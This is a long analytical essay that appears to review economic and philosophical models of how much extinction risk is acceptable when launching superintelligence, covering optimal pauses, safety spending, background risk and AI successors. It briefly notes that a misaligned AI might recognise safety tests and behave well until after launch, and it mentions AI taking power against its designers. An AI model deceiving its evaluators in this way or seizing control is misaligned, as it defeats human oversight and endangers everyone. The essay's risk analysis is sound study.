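Two people who agree that only those now alive count could therefore accept very different levels of risk. Someone who discounts at 1.5% and expects life after success to be twice as good would accept a risk of up to 80%. Someone who discounts at 3%, expects life after success to be no better, and thinks there is a 50% chance of treatments arriving after 20 years would accept only up to 12%.

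## How the figure falls when launch can wait or be made safer

The break-even probabilities so far compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk, launching now may be better than never launching but still much worse than launching in a few years.

Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model without discounting, people now alive would live another 40 years on average if superintelligence were never launched, and 700 if it were launched immediately. Waiting a little over nine years raises the average to 910, because the risk at launch falls to 19%, which more than makes up for the roughly one-fifth of people who die during the wait. A 50% risk is therefore well below the 97% break-even probability but still much too high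 to justify launching immediately.

### The immediate-launch threshold

To find the risk below which launching now beats waiting, Bostrom keeps the earlier mortality rates, m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction, g, each year. The continuous rate of safety progress, r, is then:

r = −ln(1 − g)

A yearly fall of 10% gives an r of 0.105, and a fall of 50% gives 0.693. If the risk starts at p₀, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years, and launching at that point gives each person this many expected years of life:

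E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of ordinary years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

A very short delay has three effects, each measured here per year of waiting. People gain one year of ordinary life. A fraction m₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. The risk falls by rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years per person. These effects cancel out when:

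p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best policy is to launch immediately if the risk is below this threshold, and otherwise to wait until it falls to the threshold. Discounting adds ρ to the denominator, so the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

The first two columns of results in the table come from these formulas. The last two come from applying the same reasoning to Jones's growth model, with γ at 2 and consumption growing 2% a year until launch.

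| Yearly fall in risk | 1,400-year lives, no discounting | 1,400-year lives, 3% discounting | 10% growth only | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Without safety progress, the thresholds equal the now-or-never figures. For growth alone, slow progress of 1% a year makes no difference, because at any risk above 4.9%, never launching is still better than launching now. Faster progress sharply lowers the threshold in every column. The gap between the most permissive and most cautious columns shrinks from 92 percentage points in the first row to about three in the last.

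The size of the benefit matters much less once waiting is possible. If safety improves by 10% a year, the undiscounted threshold is 18.6% for a 1,400-year life and would rise only to 19.2% for an infinitely valuable one. This is because a larger benefit increases the loss from dying before launch and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion. A small benefit still lowers the threshold. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33% for a now-or-never launch but 6.4% if launch could wait.

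Discounting can move the threshold in either direction. At the same 10% rate of progress, a 3% discount rate lowers it from 19% to 15% if life after a launch is no better than today. If life becomes twice as good, discounting raises it from 19% to 25%, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement.

### A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year

With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the risk is slightly above the undiscounted threshold of 18.63%. The best wait is the time it takes to fall that far:

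t = ln(0.20/0.1863) / 0.1054 = 0.67 years

This is about eight months. With 3% discounting, the threshold is 15.1% and the best wait is 2.6 years. Both results match the tables in the web version of Bostrom's paper.

The eight-month figure looks more precise than it is, because life expectancy barely changes with the launch date. It is 1,120 years with an immediate launch, less than a year more with the best wait of eight months, and 1,094 years with a five-year wait. Waiting five years shortens life expectancy by about 2% but lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 12%. Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as at least 390 years of their own life would prefer the five-year wait to the eight-month one.

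The model also exaggerates the harm of a short wait, because a constant mortality rate of 2.5% a year implies too many early deaths. If remaining lifetimes were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, only 1.25% of people would die in the first year. The threshold would then fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait would grow from eight months to nearly six years. This change only makes the model more realistic, but it has a larger effect than discounting at 3%.

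People of different ages would disagree about when to launch. With the original formula and no discounting, the threshold is 48% for someone with 10 years left to live and 13% for someone with 60. At a 20% risk, the first person should want to launch immediately and the second should want to wait four years.

The longest waits come from moderately slow progress. Bostrom's undiscounted results for a 50% initial risk are:

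| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls by 1% a year, too many people would die during the wait for too little extra safety, while at 90% a year, research removes most of the risk quickly. Another entry in the same table is wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives about 31.

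With discounting, some of the best waits are so long that, for people now alive, they amount to never launching. With a 50% risk, 3% discounting and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. Under the assumed constant mortality rate, about 3% of today's population would still be alive by then, but in reality everyone would be dead without new medicine.

### Pausing once the system exists

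Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers first have AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can run the real system in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress would then slow because the easiest problems would be solved first.

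In his multiphase model, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% from then on. Risk falls by 48% over the first 1.3 years, but at the 5% rate, the remaining risk falls by only 23% over the next five years.

Each rate of progress has its own threshold, the risk above which waiting is better than launching. With 3% discounting and life after a launch twice as good, the thresholds are about 3% during the first burst, 12% during the next year and 37% when progress slows to 5%. These figures ignore curvature, which lowers them somewhat. A planner who faces a 20% risk should therefore wait through both fast phases, then launch, because the risk will have fallen to 10.5%, well below the threshold for the slow phase.

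The next table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to pause after AGI arrives, along with the risk at launch calculated from his schedule. In the last column, AGI arrives after ten years, during which safety improves by 5% a year.

| Risk today | Pause if AGI is available now | Risk at launch | Pause if AGI arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10.5% | 3.6 months |
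| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% | 1.3 years |

The pauses are short even when the remaining risk is very high. A planner who starts with a 99% risk launches after 6.3 years with a 40% chance of killing everyone, since further waiting would lower the risk by only 2% a year. The best pause also depends on how many people die during the wait. If mortality fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause for an 80% risk would grow from 6.3 years to 18. If mortality doubled, perhaps because of new weapons, it would shrink to 2.6 years.

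When the planner can also speed up the work that leads to AGI, doing so is often the best choice in the model. For a 20% risk and AGI due in ten years, the best plan is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. This result depends entirely on the early burst of safety progress, and the 70% and 25% rates are assumed rather than measured. The model also assumes that rushing to AGI would not make the system more dangerous.

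Studying a dangerous system during a pause may itself be dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the risk of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the risk of training a stronger one. A pause stops only the training risk. Gan examines a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each company at 1% a month. If people faced that much risk while waiting, and safety improved by 10% a year, the catastrophe risk below which immediate launch is best would rise from 19% to 58%, with no discounting of future benefits. A long pause therefore makes sense only if developers can keep existing systems under control.

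### Launching according to test results

The planner knows the initial risk in the multiphase model, but not in Bostrom's testing model. There, the risk when AGI arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. They update their beliefs after each result and decide whether to launch or keep working.

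Such tests are good at exposing very risky systems but bad at telling moderate risks apart. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, one with a 20% risk 80% of the time, and one with a 95% risk 5% of the time. A single pass therefore multiplies the odds that a system's risk is 10% rather than 95% by 18, but multiplies the odds that it is 10% rather than 20% by only 1.125.

The best policy is to launch early after a run of passed tests and late after a run of failed ones. If AGI is available now and safety progress later slows to 5% a year, the expected wait is 1.4 years when the true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year instead, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to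 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing leaves people better off in both cases, but the gain is at most 4% in any of the eight scenarios.

The gains from testing depend on accurate results. A misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until after launch, so the most dangerous systems would pass more often than they do in the model. Developers would also have to act on failures. Bostrom says the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond.

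### Learning about harm that cannot be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a similar problem for technologies in general. In its model, many sectors can adopt a promising technology while society gradually learns how harmful it is. The paper finds that adoption should be gradual. As Jones describes the result, the reason to delay is that the damage from a harmful technology may be irreversible, while society can still adopt a safe one later.

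The abstract of the 2024 version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also reports that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. The most productive systems would also do the most harm if they went wrong, so it is worth learning more about them before adopting them.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) calls this a precautionary motive for delay. But his own result in the same paper, as summarised in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), is that faster adoption is generally better when society learns about a technology by using it. That argument can apply to today's chatbots and coding agents, but not to a launch that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

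Under Bostrom's assumptions, however, learning whether a design is fatal has little value by itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a design is certain to kill everyone, and that a year of study would reveal whether it is. Cancelling a fatal launch would preserve people's ordinary 40 years of remaining life, a gain of 0.2 × 40 = 8 expected years per person. At a mortality rate of 2.5%, deaths during the year of study would take away about 28. Study would be worth far more if developers also learned how to repair the design, since a repaired system would add up to 0.2 × 1,400 = 280 expected years. The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on whether research can make a dangerous system safe.

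### Pauses when the only benefit is growth

A pause is harder to justify if AI brings only wealth. Houlden added pauses to Jones's simple model, in which society runs a dangerous AI for a limited time. The AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause permanently lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

In most of the cases he tried, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed growth. It helped only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut risk by the larger amount. The gains reached 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses were around 0.4%. When curvature is high, society would run the AI only briefly and take little risk in total, so cutting that risk by a tenth does very little good.

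Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The best pauses in his original table included one of five years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had produced local optima instead of the best overall choice. With the error corrected, pausing is optimal in more cases, so the original table understates the case for waiting.

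### Paying for safety

Society can also lower the risk by spending more on safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At the usual value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

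In his baseline, the extinction risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and a total outlay equal to one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people now alive.

The 15.8% cannot be right on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, but he estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth only about 60%. The model appears to count the ten years of lower consumption as one, while measuring the value of life in annual consumption. If all ten years count, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only at risks above about 2.4%.

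The correction matters less for people who think the risk is high. It leaves Jones's results unchanged except that each applies to a risk ten times as large:

| Initial risk | Best yearly spending for ten years (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% |

The same problem affects Jones's simulations, which draw risks between 0% and 2%. Spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs and is zero in a third of them. His wider conclusion, that even selfish people should pay a great deal for safety, holds for anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more and accepts his very uncertain guesses about how much the spending would reduce it. If the risk starts at 10%, the recommended spending would lower it to 6.7%. That is above the 4.9% that growth alone could justify in his earlier model, but far below the 29% that growth and doubled lifespans together could justify.

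Developers could also make launch safer by reallocating computing power instead of spending money. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Moving some from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers receive 11.5% less service over 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Neither case delays more capable AI, so no one dies because cures arrive later. Even someone whose break-even probability is 97% would find it hard to defend launching at a 25% risk if developers could nearly halve that risk without postponing the launch.

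### How fast safety is improving

All of these results depend on the rate of safety progress, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Amodei has argued that current models have made safety research much more productive. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as an estimate that a regulator could use.

The numbers in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In its worked example, AI companies race at full speed for 18 months, going from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and have a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Fitting these judgments requires the hazard to halve every 2.9 months, or fall about 94% a year, when a company devotes all its computing power to safety. At that rate, the threshold for immediate launch would be below 1%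 without discounting.

At that speed, a company could meet both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline. The final model in the scenario starts with a hazard 57 times the permitted level, so research must halve it almost six times, which takes about 17 months. Gan allows 30 months in total, 12 more than full speed would take. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

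A company that started late could partly catch up because the available computing power quadruples each year in the scenario. If it spent its first year entirely on safety, it could then repeat the original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. If productivity is just high enough for a version of this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers would receive nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

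An estimate fitted to forecasters' judgments is weak evidence that safety improves by as much as 94% a year, and there is no better evidence for 10%. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they do not know how closely those counts track the risk of extinction. A fall in expert forecasts would not establish the rate either, since forecasts also respond to competition, regulation and new capabilities. The uncertainty is large enough to change the decision about when to launch. For someone who does not discount, a launch with a 5% risk should go ahead at once if safety improves by 10% a year, but should wait if it improves by 50%.

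### Who could hold a launch back

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": move quickly to AGI, then be ready to slow down before full deployment. He adds that his models treat timing as something someone can choose, when in fact no one has full control over it. The advice is also risky because competition could help developers reach AGI quickly and then prevent them from stopping.

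A leading developer could use up its lead taking extra precautions. Bostrom finds this the most attractive kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

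A six-month pause would lower a 20% risk to 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, to 14% if it falls by 50% a year, and to about 5% at the rate in Gan's scenario. Suppose a less careful rival might launch first during the pause, with a 30% risk. The pause would then lower the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken was below 37% at the 50% rate, or below 9% at the 10% rate.

Governments could impose longer pauses, either alone or by treaty. Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could backfire. Development could move to secret military projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. He thinks a limited agreement might still work if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced. Both sides would suspend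 large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle. He gives no probabilities for any of these outcomes, so his list shows what a good pause would have to avoid, but not whether pausing would be likely to do more harm than good.

He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. In his model, with a 20% initial risk and progress of 50% a year, the best pause lasts 2.6 years and raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,271. That pause would still be worthwhile with up to a 12% chance of becoming permanent. With progress of 10% a year, the best pause adds less than one year to life expectancy, and a chance of about one in 1,300 that it became permanent would cancel the gain.

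## How counting future generations changes the figure

Counting future generations, as the impersonal view does, can make the acceptable risk either much lower or much higher. If developers can launch superintelligence later, the threshold for launching immediately falls from about 19% to about 1%, because civilisation can wait much longer than a person can. If they must launch now or never, the break-even probability could approach 100%, because giving up superintelligence might mean giving up most of the future.

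### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while starlight goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

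Bostrom argues that numbers like these favour reducing existential risk over moving quickly, despite first appearances. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

This estimate holds if the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of the future's value, which is what cutting the risk by one percentage point saves. If the future lasts five billion years, the same cut is worth a delay of 50 million years. In the billion-year case, launching a year sooner is worth an extra risk of one in a billion (one percentage point divided by 10 million). For people now alive, the mortality rates in Bostrom's 2026 paper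 imply that it is worth an extra risk of about 2.4%.

The number of future people doesn't affect the result, because the losses from delay and extinction are both shares of the same total. If computers can host minds, the number of potential lives is about 10¹⁵ times larger, but the one-in-a-billion figure stays the same.

*Astronomical Waste* (2003) also considers people already alive, though its conclusions about them are much less certain. If none of them could live to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom compares the scale of that loss to world poverty, hunger and disease, and thinks preventing it would be very important but not overriding. However, he also thinks it unreasonable to put the chance of radical life extension or a similar breakthrough in their lifetimes below about 1%. Someone who cares mainly about existing people should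 then weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first, and should put more emphasis on speed. This is the central trade-off of the 2026 paper, but *Astronomical Waste* had no model to resolve it.

### When civilisation should stop waiting

The starlight lost by delaying superintelligence is negligible compared with background risk, the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. In Binder's 2021 model, delay allows more safety research but exposes civilisation to a chance h of extinction each year before launch. A successful launch ends all such dangers and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while a failed one kills everyone. The only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a successful launch.

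If the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the chance of a good outcome from launching after t years is:

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance that civilisation survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. With the current risk written as p, waiting reduces it by rp per year. But there is also a chance of h(1 − p) per year that civilisation is destroyed before a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

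rp = h(1 − p), so p = h/(h + r)

Binder states the condition differently, finding that the best time to launch is when the relative yearly gain in the chance of success equals the background extinction rate, h. The chance of success is 1 − p and grows by rp a year, so its relative gain is rp/(1 − p). Setting this equal to h gives the same rule.

In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk at launch falls by 10% a year. The formula gives a threshold of 0.94%, or 0.99% if r is rounded to 0.1. Both are below the few percent that Binder thought humanity could rationally accept. A threshold of 3% would require background risk of about 0.3% a year, or a launch risk that falls by only about 3% a year.

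The 19% threshold for existing people comes from almost the same formula, with a person's mortality rate in place of the background risk to civilisation. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the background risk in Binder's example. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20%, the best wait is eight months for existing people and 29 years on the impersonal view. Waiting 29 years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%, but about half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

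Many people care about both the living and future generations. If they think losing humanity's entire future would be exactly as bad as losing the 1,400-year lives that existing people might have, combining the two models with equal weight gives a threshold of about 11%. If they think losing the future would be ten times as bad, the threshold is 2.9%.

These low thresholds also require giving distant generations nearly full weight. With a discount rate of 3%, and a successful launch that makes the world ten times as good, the threshold in Binder's example would rise from 0.9% to about 21%. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes no discounting, although he says it could accommodate some. Many philosophers reject discounting the welfare of future people merely because they will live later. With such discounting, the impersonal view gives little reason for extra patience.

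A government that cared mainly about its own survival and faced a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war would have a threshold of 8.7%. Binder worries that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for humanity. But if safety kept improving anyway, the risk would soon fall to 8.7% without the technique, and the government would launch then. Publishing it would increase existential risk only if something would otherwise have prevented that launch, such as the end of the threat of war or an earlier launch by someone more careful.

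### If the choice is now or never

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Never building superintelligence might do that, even if humanity survived for a long time.

Let w be the expected value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of success. The break-even probability is then 1 − w. If humanity would eventually settle the galaxies safely without superintelligence, w is close to 1 and almost no risk is worth taking. But w could be low, because civilisation might be destroyed or might survive and achieve much less.

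The table combines the two, using a background risk of 0.1% a year. It assumes that a successful launch would end this risk immediately and that, without one, other progress would end it only after the number of years shown.

| Years of background risk without superintelligence | Survivors achieve the same future | Survivors achieve half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 55% |
| 200 | 18% | 59% |
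| 500 | 39% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 82% |
| Risk never ends | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last row follows from Binder's observation that a constant yearly risk eventually destroys civilisation, so any chance of escaping it is worth taking. A civilisation with a 0.1% yearly risk would last 1,000 years on average, a millionth of the billion years it might otherwise last.

The same person could therefore accept a 63% risk if the alternative were never launching, yet refuse to launch this year at a 2% risk. Similarly, when Jones's planner gave more weight to distant years, the break-even probability was either 3.1% or 91%, depending on whether longer lives also meant a larger population.

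The now-or-never figure matters for timing if a pause might become a permanent ban, which is one of Bostrom's worries. For existing people, a one-in-1,300 chance of a permanent ban could be enough to cancel the benefit of pausing. On the impersonal view, the gain in safety is so much larger that the 29-year wait would still be worthwhile with up to a 17% chance of a permanent ban, even if the ban forfeited the whole future.

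### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

Economic growth partly determines how long background risk would last without superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) models a society that divides its workers and scientists between producing consumer goods and improving safety. In the model, higher total consumption raises the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe of any kind, and more safety lowers it. As in Jones's models, richer people value survival more relative to consumption, so even an impatient society moves resources into safety.

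Yearly risk rises and then falls, like the inverted U, or Kuznets curve, that economists have proposed for pollution. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on controlling them. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky" because faster growth raises the danger at first but brings the safer period forward.

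*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simpler version, in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity must spend 50 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk and 50 years at one with a 0.2% yearly risk before it reaches safety. The chance of disaster along the way is 14%. If humanity advanced twice as fast, it would spend half as long at each level, and the chance would fall to 7%. If no safe level exists, disaster is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely.

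Both models set today's risk at 0.1% a year, but civilisation's chance of long-run survival is 19.3% in Aschenbrenner's simulation and 65% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If a successful launch removed all later danger and made the future no better in other ways, the break-even probability for a now-or-never choice would be 81% with the first simulation and 35% with the second. The break-even probability therefore depends as much on what happens over the following centuries as on today's background risk. Aschenbrenner cautions that the model's predictions are hard to test because the timescales are so long.

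The benefit of only speeding up progress is much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years of risk at slightly over 0.1% a year. If AI provided that jump but carried a one-time risk of extinction, any risk above 1.1% would outweigh the gain.

Launching superintelligence also creates transition risk, the paper's term for risk that comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Doubling the pace of development halves the time the danger lasts, so the total risk rises only if the yearly danger more than doubles. A society already sacrificing consumption for safety can respond to faster development with stricter precautions, which makes acceleration less likely to be harmful. But in the paper's main simulation, those sacrifices don't begin until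 about 25 years from now.

In one of the paper's examples, which is even closer to the case of AI, safety measures improve over time but don't speed up when technology does. Acceleration can then turn an avoidable disaster into a certain one. In Binder's model, too, the risk at launch falls with each year of waiting. The argument for faster growth applies when safety and danger advance together, so it gives little support to a faster launch when safety research needs time to catch up.

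A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that acceleration might fail if the peak of the risk curve is high enough, as it might be with AGI. A high peak alone does not reverse the result for risks that depend on the level of technology, because faster growth still shortens the time spent at the peak. The objection is stronger if reaching the peak is itself dangerous. The participant preferred to spend a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same.

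In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reports that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive "and may easily be high". In *Strategy* (2026), the business newsletter 2PM took this version to show that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. But a passage 2PM quotes from the paper supports the weaker claim that, if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, the safest growth rate may be finite, though still above zero. Zero growth can therefore be dangerous even if today's rate is not too slow.

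*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that, other things being equal, safety should get more weight than faster growth because richer societies tend to prioritise safety. It suggests working on goals other than accelerating science, without trying to slow it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say that their case for growth is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

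### How large the background risk is

The 0.1% yearly risk in these models is a conventional assumption. Aschenbrenner calls it a widely used benchmark and cites the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. The risk from natural hazards alone is much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the chance of human extinction from these hazards below one in 870,000 a year. Almost all of the 0.1% would therefore have to come from human activities, such as making nuclear or biological weapons.

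The table shows how Binder's threshold changes with background risk. The last column gives the best length of time to wait before launch if launching today carries a 20% risk and that risk falls by 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Threshold if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 93 years |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 51 years |
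| 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 29 years |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% | 8 years |

Even with a background risk of 1% a year, which would give civilisation only about a 37% chance of surviving a century, the threshold is lower than the 19% calculated for existing people. Launching superintelligence at a 20% risk of catastrophe is hard to justify on the impersonal view unless background risk is extremely high or safety research has nearly stalled.

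An estimate of the background risk could be too high if it includes AI or gives much weight to disasters that civilisation could recover from. Aschenbrenner's examples of existential risk include powerful AI as well as nuclear war and pandemics, but counting AI here would treat the danger of launching superintelligence as a reason to launch it. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be terrible for people now alive, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would only slightly lower the value of a billion-year future.

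Bostrom expects existential risk from other powerful technologies to increase. That increase would favour launching superintelligence earlier, if superintelligence could control those dangers. If it only halved a background risk of 0.1% and changed nothing else, Binder's threshold would fall from 0.9% to about 0.5%, and the now-or-never figure would be 50%.

### Whether the future would be long and good

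The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether humanity's future would be long enough to justify giving it overwhelming weight. According to Harris's account, Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If civilisation survives one danger only to meet another soon afterwards, avoiding the first adds relatively little time to its future.

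If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1% forever, with or without superintelligence, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, less than the 1,400 years that Bostrom hopes each living person could have. If the population also stayed constant, future generations could not greatly outweigh the living. A one-point cut in the risk at launch would be worth about ten years of delay rather than 10 million. For someone who cares about both groups, the threshold would then be closer to the one for existing people.

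Anyone who expects a vast future must therefore assume that the present danger is temporary. According to Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for this, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 model, technology can raise the danger directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands the criticism. It still assumes that policy responds well to the danger and that spending on safety keeps working as technologies become more powerful. The model makes a temporary period of danger plausible, but doesn't show that humanity is in one.

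A long future might also be bad. Binder leaves out s-risks, the possibility of suffering on a vast scale. Suppose one failed launch in ten led to a future ten times as bad as success would be good, and the other nine ended all life. The expected loss from a failure would double, so the threshold would fall from 0.94% to 0.47%.

Successful launches could differ greatly in value too. An obedient superintelligence might serve a dictator or preserve its builders' moral errors. If a year of preparation made the future after a successful launch 1% better, the gain would be ten times the expected loss from that year's 0.1% background risk. Waiting another year would then be right even if the chance of extinction from AI were already zero. Binder's model cannot account for this gain because it assigns all good outcomes the same value.

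### Whether AI successors would have value

An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies, and on the impersonal view its civilisation could have value of its own. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk allows for this because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only to humans.

Much depends on whether such AI would be conscious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might slowly lose influence to AI, cites Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing and might produce extraordinary technology, but has no conscious beings left to enjoy it. If AI successors had rich and happy lives, human extinction would still be a terrible loss for the people who died, but it would not destroy most of the future's value.

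Let a be the value of the AI successors' civilisation as a share of the value of success. A failed launch then loses only 1 − a of that value, so Binder's threshold becomes:

p = h / ((h + r) × (1 − a))

With background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold rises from 0.9% to 1.9% if the AI successors' civilisation is worth half as much as success. It reaches 19%, the same as when only existing people are counted, only if their civilisation is worth 95% as much. A 20% chance that their civilisation is worth as much as success, and is otherwise worth nothing, raises the threshold only to 1.2%.

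A now-or-never choice is more sensitive to the value of AI successors. The break-even probability becomes (1 − w)/(1 − a), where w is again the relative value of never launching. With w at 65%, as in the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the break-even probability rises from 35% when a is zero to 50% when a is 30%. If a is 65% or more, even certain human extinction would be acceptable on this view. Someone who counts only the welfare of people now alive would reject that conclusion, because those people would get none of the benefits.

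Consciousness alone would not make a high value of *a* plausible. An AI that took power against its designers' wishes might create few conscious minds, or it might create many that suffered, in which case *a* would be negative. A successful launch could also lead to a civilisation made up largely of digital minds, with goals people had chosen carefully. AI successors therefore weaken the case for waiting only to the extent that an uncontrolled AI would build a future nearly as good as the one people could have reached with more time.

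## Whether expected value is the right test

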